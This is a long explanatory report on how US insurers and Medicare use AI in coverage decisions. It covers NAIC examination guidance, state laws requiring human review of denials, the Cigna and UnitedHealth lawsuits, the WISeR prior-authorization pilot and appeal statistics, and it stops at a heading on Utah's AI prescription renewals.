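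In 2026, twelve states tested a set of questions for examining how insurers use AI. The NAIC first called it an evaluation tool, then renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the new name was meant to reduce confusion, since the document isn't a certification, a rating or a new law.

The August draft, published by the NAIC (2026), has four optional parts:

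- **Uses of AI:** how many systems the insurer has in areas such as claims and fraud, and how many models directly affect consumers, including through settlements and denials.
- **Governance:** whether a person is in the loop, how the insurer finds and fixes errors, how it assesses whether actions are reversible, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system.
- **High-risk models:** their limitations, how the insurer tests them and any action that regulators have taken over them.
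- **Data:** where the models' data come from, with a checklist that includes income, criminal convictions, social media and voice analysis.

The draft sets no maximum for automatic payments and lets each insurer set its own criteria for a high-risk model. An insurer could reasonably classify software that pays AUD 250 claims as low-risk, although thousands of small errors can add up. Examiners would still see the software in the first part if it directly affected consumers, but they might not ask for details.

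Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's working group in August that agents which route and pay claims need especially strong controls. According to the published minutes, his suggestions included clear limits on what the agent can do, a log of its actions, a way to reverse them and a person with authority to override it. He thought most insurers' agents were still in early pilots. When he asked insurers about governance, they most consistently answered that a human was in the loop, but he had seen little documentation.

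A later draft, version 7.0, would have examiners look more closely at that answer. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes guidance on whether reviewers have real authority to change decisions and are qualified to judge the AI tool, and whether the insurer can show that review works, for example through override and escalation rates. Examiners would also ask which changes to a model require new approval or testing. The working group planned to present this version for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14–17 November 2026.

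An override rate, like the acceptance rate for a coding agent's requests, doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. Examiners could learn more by asking what share of planted errors reviewers catch. They could also ask for the results of random checks on claims paid without human review, since override rates don't cover them.

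## Rules that require a person to decide a health insurance denial

A patient may have to go without an operation if an insurer's software wrongly refuses to pay for it, whereas a wrongly refused claim for spoiled food costs the customer a few hundred dollars. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen US states with rules on how health insurers use AI in coverage decisions. Most of these rules let software approve care alone but require a person, usually a clinician, to take part in a denial on medical grounds. They differ in how much that person has to do.

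### How an insurer refuses care or payment

Health insurers generally pay only for medically necessary treatment, and they check this before, during or after the treatment. For prior authorization, a doctor sends the insurer a request, and the insurer approves it, refuses it or offers to cover something cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) cites a federal commission's summary of the evidence. Some studies in that summary found that prior authorization can cut costs without lowering the quality of care, but the commission also found that it can delay or prevent care that patients need.

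In a review after treatment, the dispute is about who pays for the care, and a denial can leave the hospital or the patient with the bill.

Downcoding is a partial refusal to pay. Doctors bill with codes for particular services, and the insurer replaces the code on the bill with one for a cheaper service. In a hypothetical case, a doctor bills $150 for a complex visit and the insurer pays $110 for a simple one. The doctor may not appeal, because an hour of staff time may cost more than the missing $40. Over 100,000 such visits, the insurer would save $4 million, whether or not the visits were simple.

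### Why software may approve alone

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) states the common pattern most clearly. Algorithms "may be used to process and approve prior authorization requests", but they may not be used "without human review to deny care" on medical grounds. The insurer chose the software and bears most of the cost of a wrong approval, but a wrong denial harms the patient.

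Insurers' best argument for automation is speed. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, 700 of them plainly meet the insurer's criteria, and a clinician needs ten minutes to review any request. Reviewing them all takes 167 hours. If software approves the 700 within seconds, those patients don't have to wait, and clinicians need only 50 hours for the rest. A law that also required a clinician to review approvals would delay those 700 patients without protecting them.

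Insurers report using AI more for approvals than for denials. In an NAIC survey that the Kansas researchers summarize, 68% of companies selling individual health insurance were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 12% to deny them. But these answers may understate AI's part in denials. Software that approves 700 of 1,000 requests also picks out the other 300, and it may send them to the clinician with a recommendation to refuse.

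A 2024 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, found that 61% of doctors surveyed were concerned that insurers' AI was increasing denials, but it did not measure the denials themselves. When state legislators discussed a model law on AI in claims in 2025, insurance industry representatives called it premature, according to the AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

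### One quick signature under different laws

Suppose a surgeon requests prior authorization for a knee operation, and the insurer requires six weeks of physiotherapy first. The patient has done this, and the physiotherapist's notes are on page 30 of the file. The insurer's software misses them and writes two lines: "No record of six weeks' physiotherapy. Recommend denial." A physician at the insurer opens the case, reads the two lines and signs the denial. A court might read some of the laws differently than suggested here.

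The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) forbids insurers from using AI "as the sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on medical grounds. A physician's quick signature may satisfy this rule, because the insurer can argue that the physician's agreement was a second basis, and the wording doesn't specify how much the physician has to contribute. A regulator could reply that a physician who knew only what the software had written added nothing to it.

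Iowa adds stricter requirements for requests made from January 2027. If a physician made the request, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty may deny it. The reviewing physician must sign a statement of the specific reasons for the denial, and the insurer must attest to the reviewer's expertise. A dermatologist who signed the knee denial would breach this rule. An orthopaedic surgeon who read the same two lines might not, because the act does not expressly require reviewers to consider medical records until an appeal.

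Georgia's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) bars software from issuing a denial until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates". The software also may not "supersede the judgment" of that peer, who is broadly a clinician in a comparable field. A physician who reads two lines and agrees with the software may count as participating, and it would be hard to show that the software had superseded that physician's judgment. Summaries often group Georgia with Iowa because the bill's title refers to decisions based "solely" on AI, but that word doesn't appear in the operative text.

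California's wording is much more demanding. Under *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on medical grounds, whether or not it acts alone. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide "by reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The physician in the example looked at none of these, so the denial almost certainly breaches the law. The software's summary left out the physiotherapy, which weakens any claim by the insurer that it counted as the patient's history. Washington's law contains the same list, so the quick signature probably breaches that law too.

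The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" and "exercise independent medical judgment", and not to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Opening one case at a time probably satisfies the requirement of individual review, while signing a batch would not. But a physician who opens each case and relies only on the recommendation breaches the other two requirements. This breach is hard to prove because the physician can claim to have judged from experience, and Arizona doesn't list what a reviewer must read. California has such a list, which gives a regulator something to check.

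Arizona's law does not mention AI. The legislature dropped text from an earlier version that would have banned the use of AI in denials. The final version restricts AI less, since software may still recommend a denial, but it also applies when a director signs whatever a nurse or an outside contractor recommends.

The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) uses nearly the same words as Arizona's law but adds an exception. If a reviewer who is unfamiliar with the patient's condition consults a specialist, the reviewer no longer has to exercise independent medical judgment. The ban on relying solely on another source still applies, so quickly signing off on that source's recommendation would still breach the law.

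In Alabama, the outcome depends more on the physician's qualifications than on what the physician did. Under the Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), a decision to deny, delay or modify a request on medical grounds "shall always be made by" a clinician competent to evaluate the AI's conclusions. A competent physician who barely looks at the case may satisfy this rule. Insurers that use AI must also base their decisions on the patient's medical history, which this insurer arguably did not do. But the insurer can meet these requirements through an attestation by its own representative, based on "reasonable reliance" on internal policies and outside suppliers.

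Texas appears to have the strictest wording. According to the American Medical Association, a 2025 law there forbids using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". An insurer whose system recommends denials to a physician would have to argue that recommending a denial is not part of making it, which seems a weak argument when the physician read only the recommendation.

### What a regulator would need to see

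A signature identifies the person responsible but doesn't show what that person read. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that in September 2025 Arizona stopped requiring the medical director's physical signature on prior authorization denials. Insurers must still keep internal records of which director was responsible, but those records would not show whether the director rushed the decision either.

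The best evidence of whether a physician considered the patient's history would be the insurer's computer logs, which could show when the physician opened and closed the case and which documents they viewed. A regulator would also want the software's original recommendation, to compare with the denial letter. If the letter repeats the software's words, and the physician closed the case after 12 seconds without opening the patient's file, the insurer can hardly claim that anyone considered that history.

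A single log can be misleading, because the physician may have read the file the day before. A pattern over many cases is stronger evidence. A physician who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each on average. If the insurer reverses a large share of the denials that patients appeal, that also suggests first reviews miss things, although the figure leaves out patients who never appeal.

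Some of the laws help doctors find out how a denial was decided. California's denial notices must give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. Iowa will let that doctor demand a consultation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days. In the knee case, the surgeon could ask about page 30. Maryland monitors denials more broadly. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) report in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* that insurers there must tell the state every quarter how many denials they issued and whether AI was used, and that the insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise.

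A bill in the Louisiana Legislature would presume a denial invalid if AI materially contributed to it, unless the insurer shows that a person reached the decision independently through documented clinical judgment. Shifting the burden of proof to the insurer makes sense because the insurer holds the logs, and a patient usually can't get them without a lawsuit.

Penalties also vary. California can fine an insurer for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. Alabama caps fines at $5,000, which is less than many operations cost, and allows them only for repeat violations frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. It can also suspend or revoke the insurer's licence for such a pattern. That is a much greater threat, but regulators may hesitate to do this to a company that covers many of the state's residents.

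### Downcoding in Indiana and Illinois

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) forbids insurers from downcoding a claim on medical grounds solely by automated means unless "an employee or contractor of the insurer" has reviewed the patient's medical record. The act doesn't require this reviewer to be a healthcare professional, although Silverboard and colleagues describe the reviewer as one. A clerk could therefore do the review, but even a physician would have to read the record and not just the software's two lines of output.

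Indiana also bars doctors and hospitals from using automation to submit claims unless a person involved in preparing the claims has reviewed them. This addresses insurers' complaint that billing software can choose codes that pay too much, just as an insurer's software can choose codes that pay too little. Doctors can appeal similar downcoded claims in batches, which makes it worthwhile to contest 500 reductions of $40 each.

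The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act* lets software flag claims, but a "natural person" must make or review every decision to downcode. That person must consider the information the doctor put on the claim but doesn't have to open the medical record. The Act requires a review of medical records only if the doctor disputes the decision. A different person with experience of providing the service must then review all the pertinent records the doctor sent.

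### Medicare Advantage and employer-funded plans

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the traditional Medicare programme for older and disabled Americans, follow federal rules on coverage decisions instead of these state laws. The Kansas researchers quote a federal rule, in effect since January 2024, that lets these plans use AI but requires decisions on medical necessity to reflect "the circumstances of each specific individual". A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review those decisions. In traditional Medicare, the government is testing AI-assisted prior authorization through its WISeR model.

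The quick signature might count as a review under this rule. The denial would still be open to challenge because it ignored the patient's physiotherapy, and the file would prove that without any logs. The federal wording is therefore more useful when the software has made a visible mistake than when its reasoning is plausible and the case needed a clinician's judgment.

In November 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare proposed adding a requirement that plans provide services equitably, whether people or automated systems make the decisions. It left the requirement out of the final rule in April 2025 and said it would keep considering whether to regulate further.

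Many people with insurance through a job are also outside the state laws. States can regulate a policy that an employer buys from an insurance company. But if a private employer pays its workers' medical claims from its own money, the plan is self-funded and falls under ERISA, a 1974 federal law that largely prevents states from regulating such plans as insurance. The Illinois act expressly excludes these plans. Insurance companies often administer self-funded plans, so two people in Iowa with cards from the same company can have different rights when it denies a knee operation. The Iowa and Illinois acts both cover some plans for government employees.

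Congress could override the state laws for everyone else too. Silverboard and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Congress had not yet passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare. A federal law that displaced state rules on AI would probably affect these statutes unevenly. Iowa's ban on using AI as the sole basis for a denial would be an obvious target because it regulates AI by name, but Arizona's act might survive because it regulates medical directors.

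### Delay and requests for more documents

An insurer can also delay care without denying it. In the knee case, the software could request the physiotherapy notes from the surgeon instead of recommending a denial. The patient would then have no decision to appeal, and a law that covers only denials would not require a clinician to look at the case.

The table shows how far each law deals with this. RISE Health and *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) both give July 2026 as the start of Iowa's restriction on AI, although the state's rules on reviewers start later.

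| Law | In force from | What it does about delay before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Software may not delay care on medical grounds; decision within five business days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Washington | June 2026 | AI may not be the sole means of delay; decision on electronic requests within three days, or one if urgent |
| Arizona | July 2026 | Nothing |
| Iowa | July 2026; reviewer rules January 2027 | AI may not be the sole basis for delay; the reviewer rules cover only denials and downgrades |
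| Indiana | July 2026 | Nothing; its limits on automation concern billing |
| Alabama | October 2026 | A clinician must make any decision to delay on medical grounds |
| Georgia | January 2027 | Nothing |
| Utah | January 2027 | Decision within seven days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Illinois | January 2028 | Nothing; it covers only downcoding |

Nebraska's 2025 law also bars using AI as the sole basis for a delay. Federal prior authorization deadlines for Medicare and Medicaid plans took effect in January 2026. Utah Retirement Systems' *SB 319 Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* describes Utah's bill as modelled on those deadlines.

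It is unclear whether asking for a document counts as delaying care on medical grounds. An insurer would probably call it paperwork, and the acts in Alabama, Iowa and Washington define many terms but not "delay". Requiring a clinician for each request wouldn't always help patients, because software that notices a missing page within seconds can save a week.

Deadlines avoid this problem, but their effect depends heavily on when they start to run. Under the final text of Utah's bill, the seven days begin only when the insurer has "all necessary information". Suppose the insurer waits seven days before asking for the physiotherapy notes, and the surgeon sends them on day 10. On day 17 it asks for a new X-ray, which arrives on day 20, and it decides on day 27. If both documents were really necessary, the insurer has met the deadline, even though a sponsor of the bill wrote in Deseret News (2026)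 that insurers are free to review but "not free to stall". Utah is stricter about urgent requests, for which the insurer must name the missing information within one business day and decide within two business days of receiving it.

Washington's rule would make this sequence much harder. For an electronic request, the insurer has one day from submission to ask for anything that is missing, so a first request on day 7 would be late. In California, insurers may ask only for information that is reasonably necessary. If they can't decide in time, they must tell the doctor and the patient in writing what is missing and when to expect a decision.

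Delays after treatment mainly affect whoever is waiting to be paid. From 2027, Iowa will give insurers 45 days to finish auditing a claim after they receive the documents they requested. If the state finds a violation after a hearing, the insurer must approve the claim and pay it with 10% annual interest. Washington passed a separate law in 2026 that requires insurers to pay complete claims within 30 days and regulates requests for more information, according to the Washington State Hospital Association (WSHA, 2026).

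Utah will also require insurers to report the average and median time from receiving a request to deciding it. Both calculations would count all 27 days in the knee case, but the median could still be short when many patients wait that long. If software approves 70% of requests within seconds and the other 30% take 27 days, the median is a few seconds and the average is about eight days. Utah combines the figures for all services, so even the average could be low despite long waits for knee operations if many routine scans are approved quickly.

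## How human review of denials has worked in practice

Journalists, lawsuits and public-records requests have revealed much about three US systems in which software helps decide what an insurer refuses and a clinician, at least formally, makes the final decision. The insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth dispute much of what critics say about two of them, and no court has yet decided who is right. The US government runs the third.

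### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to review claims for tests and treatments that patients have already had. The software checks the procedure on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If the procedure is on the list, the system can approve the claim automatically. If not, it flags the claim, and one of Cigna's doctors signs the denial. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) cites former employees who said the list focused on procedures that typically cost a few hundred dollars.

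In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told them that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", a remark repeated in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* says that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, and that one medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month.

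At that pace, 60,000 denials take 20 hours. Three minutes each would take 3,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 19 doctors.

More time would have helped only if the reviewing doctors had used it to open the patients' files. A mismatch between procedure and diagnosis can mean that the test was unnecessary, that the doctor's office entered the wrong code, or that the patient had an unusual reason for the test, and the patient's file might show which.

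Cigna also had little financial reason to open the files. A careful review of a denial, unlike one of a payment, can only lead the insurer to pay more. In an invented example where reading a file costs $25 and 10% of $300 denials are wrong, reading every file would cost the insurer $25 a claim plus an average of $30 in additional payments. Appeals, regulators and lawsuits give insurers some reason to read the files, but the former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay the bill rather than appeal.

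Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, which the software approves when the diagnosis code is correct. That may well be true, but Cigna could still have denied the remaining claims in batches. A former official who helped design the system said his team had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

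Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 (Kisting-Leung v. Cigna). They allege that Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that the directors did not review the claims. Cigna answered that the suits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In a later filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label doesn't matter much for the approval gate, since a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a lookup table as easily as that of a neural network.

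In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed* explains that the claims for unpaid benefits failed because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Courthouse News reported that three of the six plaintiffs also lacked standing because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. Patients evidently find it hard to tell whether software played a part in a denial. The other three plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its duty to act in their interest and broke California's unfair competition law.

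The case has moved slowly since then. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the two sides had agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The 1.2-second figure is therefore still based on the internal records the journalists saw.

### nH Predict and Lokken v. UnitedHealth

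nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. It comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, which is one of the largest sellers of Medicare Advantage plans.

Suppose the software predicts that a patient will need 17 days of care, the median for similar patients. About half of those patients will need longer, so an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut off about half of them too early, even if the software worked perfectly. The estimate alone therefore can't justify a denial. Someone has to look at the patient before the insurer stops paying, and the lawsuit is about whether anyone with real authority did.

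The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors' judgment and that its staff were under pressure to keep to the software's estimates. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes its coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the software as a tool its care coordinators use.

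If the allegation about pressure is true, this failure differs from the one at Cigna. A care coordinator could visit the patient, see that she can't yet climb the stairs to her flat, and still end the stay because a manager compares each case with the estimate. Giving that coordinator more time or better records wouldn't help. The recruiters and bankers who followed a discriminatory AI because their pay depended on it were in a similar position.

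On 13 February 2025, the judge dismissed some of the families' claims and let others proceed. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that the surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which state that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The court therefore doesn't have to decide whether nH Predict is accurate, because the claims concern whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions.

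UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first round of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named patients, and the judge refused in September 2025. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce all or some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested (Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). These rulings on access to evidence favoured the families but did not decide whether the allegations are true.

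The court has not yet approved the case as a class action. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the families' experts on that question to September. By August the two sides were arguing over the families' demand that UnitedHealth refund part of the premiums. The families argue that members didn't get the kind of insurance they paid for. UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. The families object in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth could have raised this defence months earlier.

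Besides helping to settle the legal question, the documents could show whether staff enforced the estimates. If 90% of stays ended within a day of the estimate, that could mean staff enforced the estimates, or only that the estimates were good. It would be more telling to see how often UnitedHealth agreed when patients' own doctors asked for more days, and what happened to coordinators who agreed often.

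### What investigators found about Medicare Advantage

Two official investigations are relevant to the allegations but don't prove them. In October 2024, the Democratic majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, based on documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The three cover 60% of Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge's *Senate Report on MA Plans Reveals Troubling Data*. Between 2019 and 2022, all three refused prior authorization for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) at far higher rates than for other care, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024). The staff accused the insurers of targeting expensive stays to raise profits.

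Axios (2024) reported that the staff also found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose every year while it was introducing automated processes. The timing fits the families' account, but UnitedHealthcare could have tightened its criteria in the same years. LeadingAge, which represents non-profit nursing homes, reports a huge increase in requests, and the denial rate could also have risen because the additional requests were weaker.

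*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers June 2024 requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The contractor naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

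The inspector general doesn't mention nH Predict, and the figures don't directly measure its performance. They concern whether a patient gets into a nursing facility, while nH Predict estimates how long the patient needs care. naviHealth may also have handled different kinds of patients. Still, the figures suggest that naviHealth's first reviews missed something that a second review usually found.

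### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to ask permission before treating someone. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began to require this prior authorization for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. The trial, called WISeR, will run until the end of 2031 unless Congress stops it. CMS assigned each state to a private company that uses AI to review the requests. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors can instead treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

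A licensed clinician has to review every refusal. For requests made in advance, approvals don't need this review, so software could approve them alone. Much less is known about what the clinician sees. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, says there is little information about the AI systems.

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a procedure, and nothing when they approve one. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS starts from the average cost of the procedure in the region, then applies a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for the speed and accuracy of its decisions. If a refused procedure counts as $1,000 of savings after the discount and the company's rate is 25%, the company earns $250 before that adjustment. Records that EFF obtained show that a low quality score reduces payments by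 only 5% to 10%, so the company would still earn at least $225.

CMS has other safeguards, and they probably matter more. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company has to pay for each new review, and it loses its fee if it changes its mind or someone wins an appeal. Let g be the share of wrongly refused requests that doctors give up on, and r the cost of another review. Refusing a request that deserves approval then pays, on average, when

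g × $225 > (1 − g) × r

If a review costs $30 (r), the company breaks even on wrong refusals when about 12% of doctors give up (g). It loses money if one doctor in ten gives up, and makes about $21 per wrong refusal if one in five does. Making it easy to resubmit may therefore protect patients better than the quality score does. The $30 is an invented figure, and the calculation leaves out CMS's audits and its power to withhold payment or end the contract.

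CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme. Medicare created a similar incentive when it paid auditors a share of what they recovered, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) recalls that their denials led to a large backlog of appeals.

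### The first months of WISeR

The earliest failures were mostly administrative. The companies were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. In Arizona, the company had sent none. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also traces some delays to faulty portals and billing mismatches instead of the AI.

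The Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Only refusals need a clinician's review, so approving everything meets the rule without any human review, but it doesn't save Medicare any money.

Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington state, has a more worrying record. It refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions", and later required a corrective action plan because Virtix had missed the 72-hour limit. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Virtix refused a steroid injection for Michael Edgerly, a veteran who couldn't walk because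 of back pain, after three weeks, and getting it approved took another four.

In an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks now needed four to eight weeks just for approval. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so they have a reason to complain. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish whether anyone lost care they needed.

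Some evidence suggests that human reviewers corrected the software, or at least the first decision. AASM, a society for sleep medicine, summarizes EFF's complaint, which cites a Washington Post analysis of requests in Texas. The approval rate was 62% at first and 84% after human review. If these were the same requests, reviewers reversed more than half of the initial refusals (22 of every 38), so they weren't confirming refusals automatically. They may have reversed them because doctors had sent more documents by then.

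The best research so far is a letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they measured how use of the affected procedures changed in the six states between 2024–2025 and the first half of 2026, then subtracted the change in the rest of the country. By this measure, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other procedures by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't need prior authorization. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

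The fall in procedures counts in the programme's favour, because CMS chose these procedures as prone to fraud and waste, and some of the missing ones were probably of little use to anyone. But Neprash said that the researchers can't yet tell whether the care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed, since a procedure that moved from May to July would count as a reduction. The study also compared prior authorization with none, so it can't show what the software contributed, and clinicians working without AI might have produced the same fall.

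Congress may stop funding WISeR before this question is answered. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. The Senate voted in July against taking up a repeal. But the law that funds the programme expires on 11 December, and a House committee has approved a bill that would end the funding.

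### Appeal as a second gate

An appeal gives a denial another check, but only if the patient or doctor requests it. The share of wrong denials that appeals catch is the share that people appeal times the share of those that the insurer reverses.

The table gives the current figures for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage. The figures for all services come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health research organization KFF. The others come from two reports by the inspector general, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together. The last column is the product of the two before it.

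| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed, out of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The success rates in the fourth column range from 36% to 95%, and newspapers quote the 95%. But the last column hardly varies across the three kinds of post-acute care, because patients refused a nursing facility appealed less often and won more often, and these differences largely cancel out.

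Denial rates can mislead in a similar way. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Elevance Health 4.2%, according to ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026). But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will have a low denial rate because most of those requests are easy to approve.

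Patients who win an appeal have still had to wait for care. An initial denial delayed post-acute care by five or six days on average, and many patients have to pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital.

The insurer may also save money by wrongly denying care. Traditional Medicare pays $16,000 on average for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. If an insurer wrongly refused 100 such stays and patients appealed and won at the usual rates, it would pay for 17 and avoid paying about $1.3 million for the other 83. The real saving would be smaller, because the insurer would still pay for whatever care those patients got instead.

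Appeals are harder to obtain under WISeR. DLA Piper notes that doctors can appeal only after they have performed the procedure and Medicare has refused to pay, so someone has to risk the cost of treatment first. Before treatment, they can only resubmit the request. Members of Congress asked CMS for data on appeals in June 2026 (Representative DelBene's office, 2026).

### Why a 95% reversal rate is not a 95% error rate

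Of every 100 denials for skilled nursing facilities, patients appealed 18 and won 17. Nobody checked the other 82, so the reversal rate doesn't establish how many denials were wrong. The share could be anywhere from 17%, if all 82 were correct, to 99%, if none were.

People don't choose at random which denials to appeal, so two insurers that make the same number of mistakes can have very different reversal rates. Suppose each issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong. At the first, doctors appeal only when they are almost certain to win, so they contest 95 of the wrong denials and 5 of the right ones. A fair reviewer reverses 95% of the denials appealed. At the second, patients appeal every denial, and the same reviewer reverses 20%. Judged by reversal rate, the first insurer looks nearly five times as bad. It also leaves 105 wrong denials in place, because nobody appealed them, while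 all of the second insurer's wrong denials are reversed.

Some patients with excellent cases may also never appeal, because they are frail, confused or alone and have nobody to help them. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* repeats the inspector general's concern about denials that were never appealed, which seems justified for these patients.

Even the lower figure of 17% is based on the assumption that every reversal corrects a mistake. But the doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal, in which case the first reviewer was right, given the original file. KFF suggests that insurers may also give in to the few who appeal, whatever the merits, because a denial they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts their public quality rating. The AHA reports that reversal rates on appeal for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from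 14% to 86% across insurers.

So a 95% reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, but it is a poor measure of the error rate across all denials. To measure that rate, independent clinicians would have to take a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed, and decide each one from the full file. A sample of 400 would estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points.

The inspector general has instead recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. The data would not show which denials were wrong, but they would show where denials are concentrated, which could help the clinicians decide where to look first. Insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some of those residents could perhaps get the care they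 needed where they were, but nobody can tell how many without reviewing their files.

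## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions, and it plans to remove the physician's prior approval in stages. A wrongly approved prescription can injure the patient, whereas the insurer mainly bears the cost when its software wrongly approves care. Doctronic, which built the system, began the trial in December 2025. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the trial as the first known US attempt to rely solely on AI for renewals, but physicians were still approving every renewal in October 2026.

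### From the request to the pharmacy

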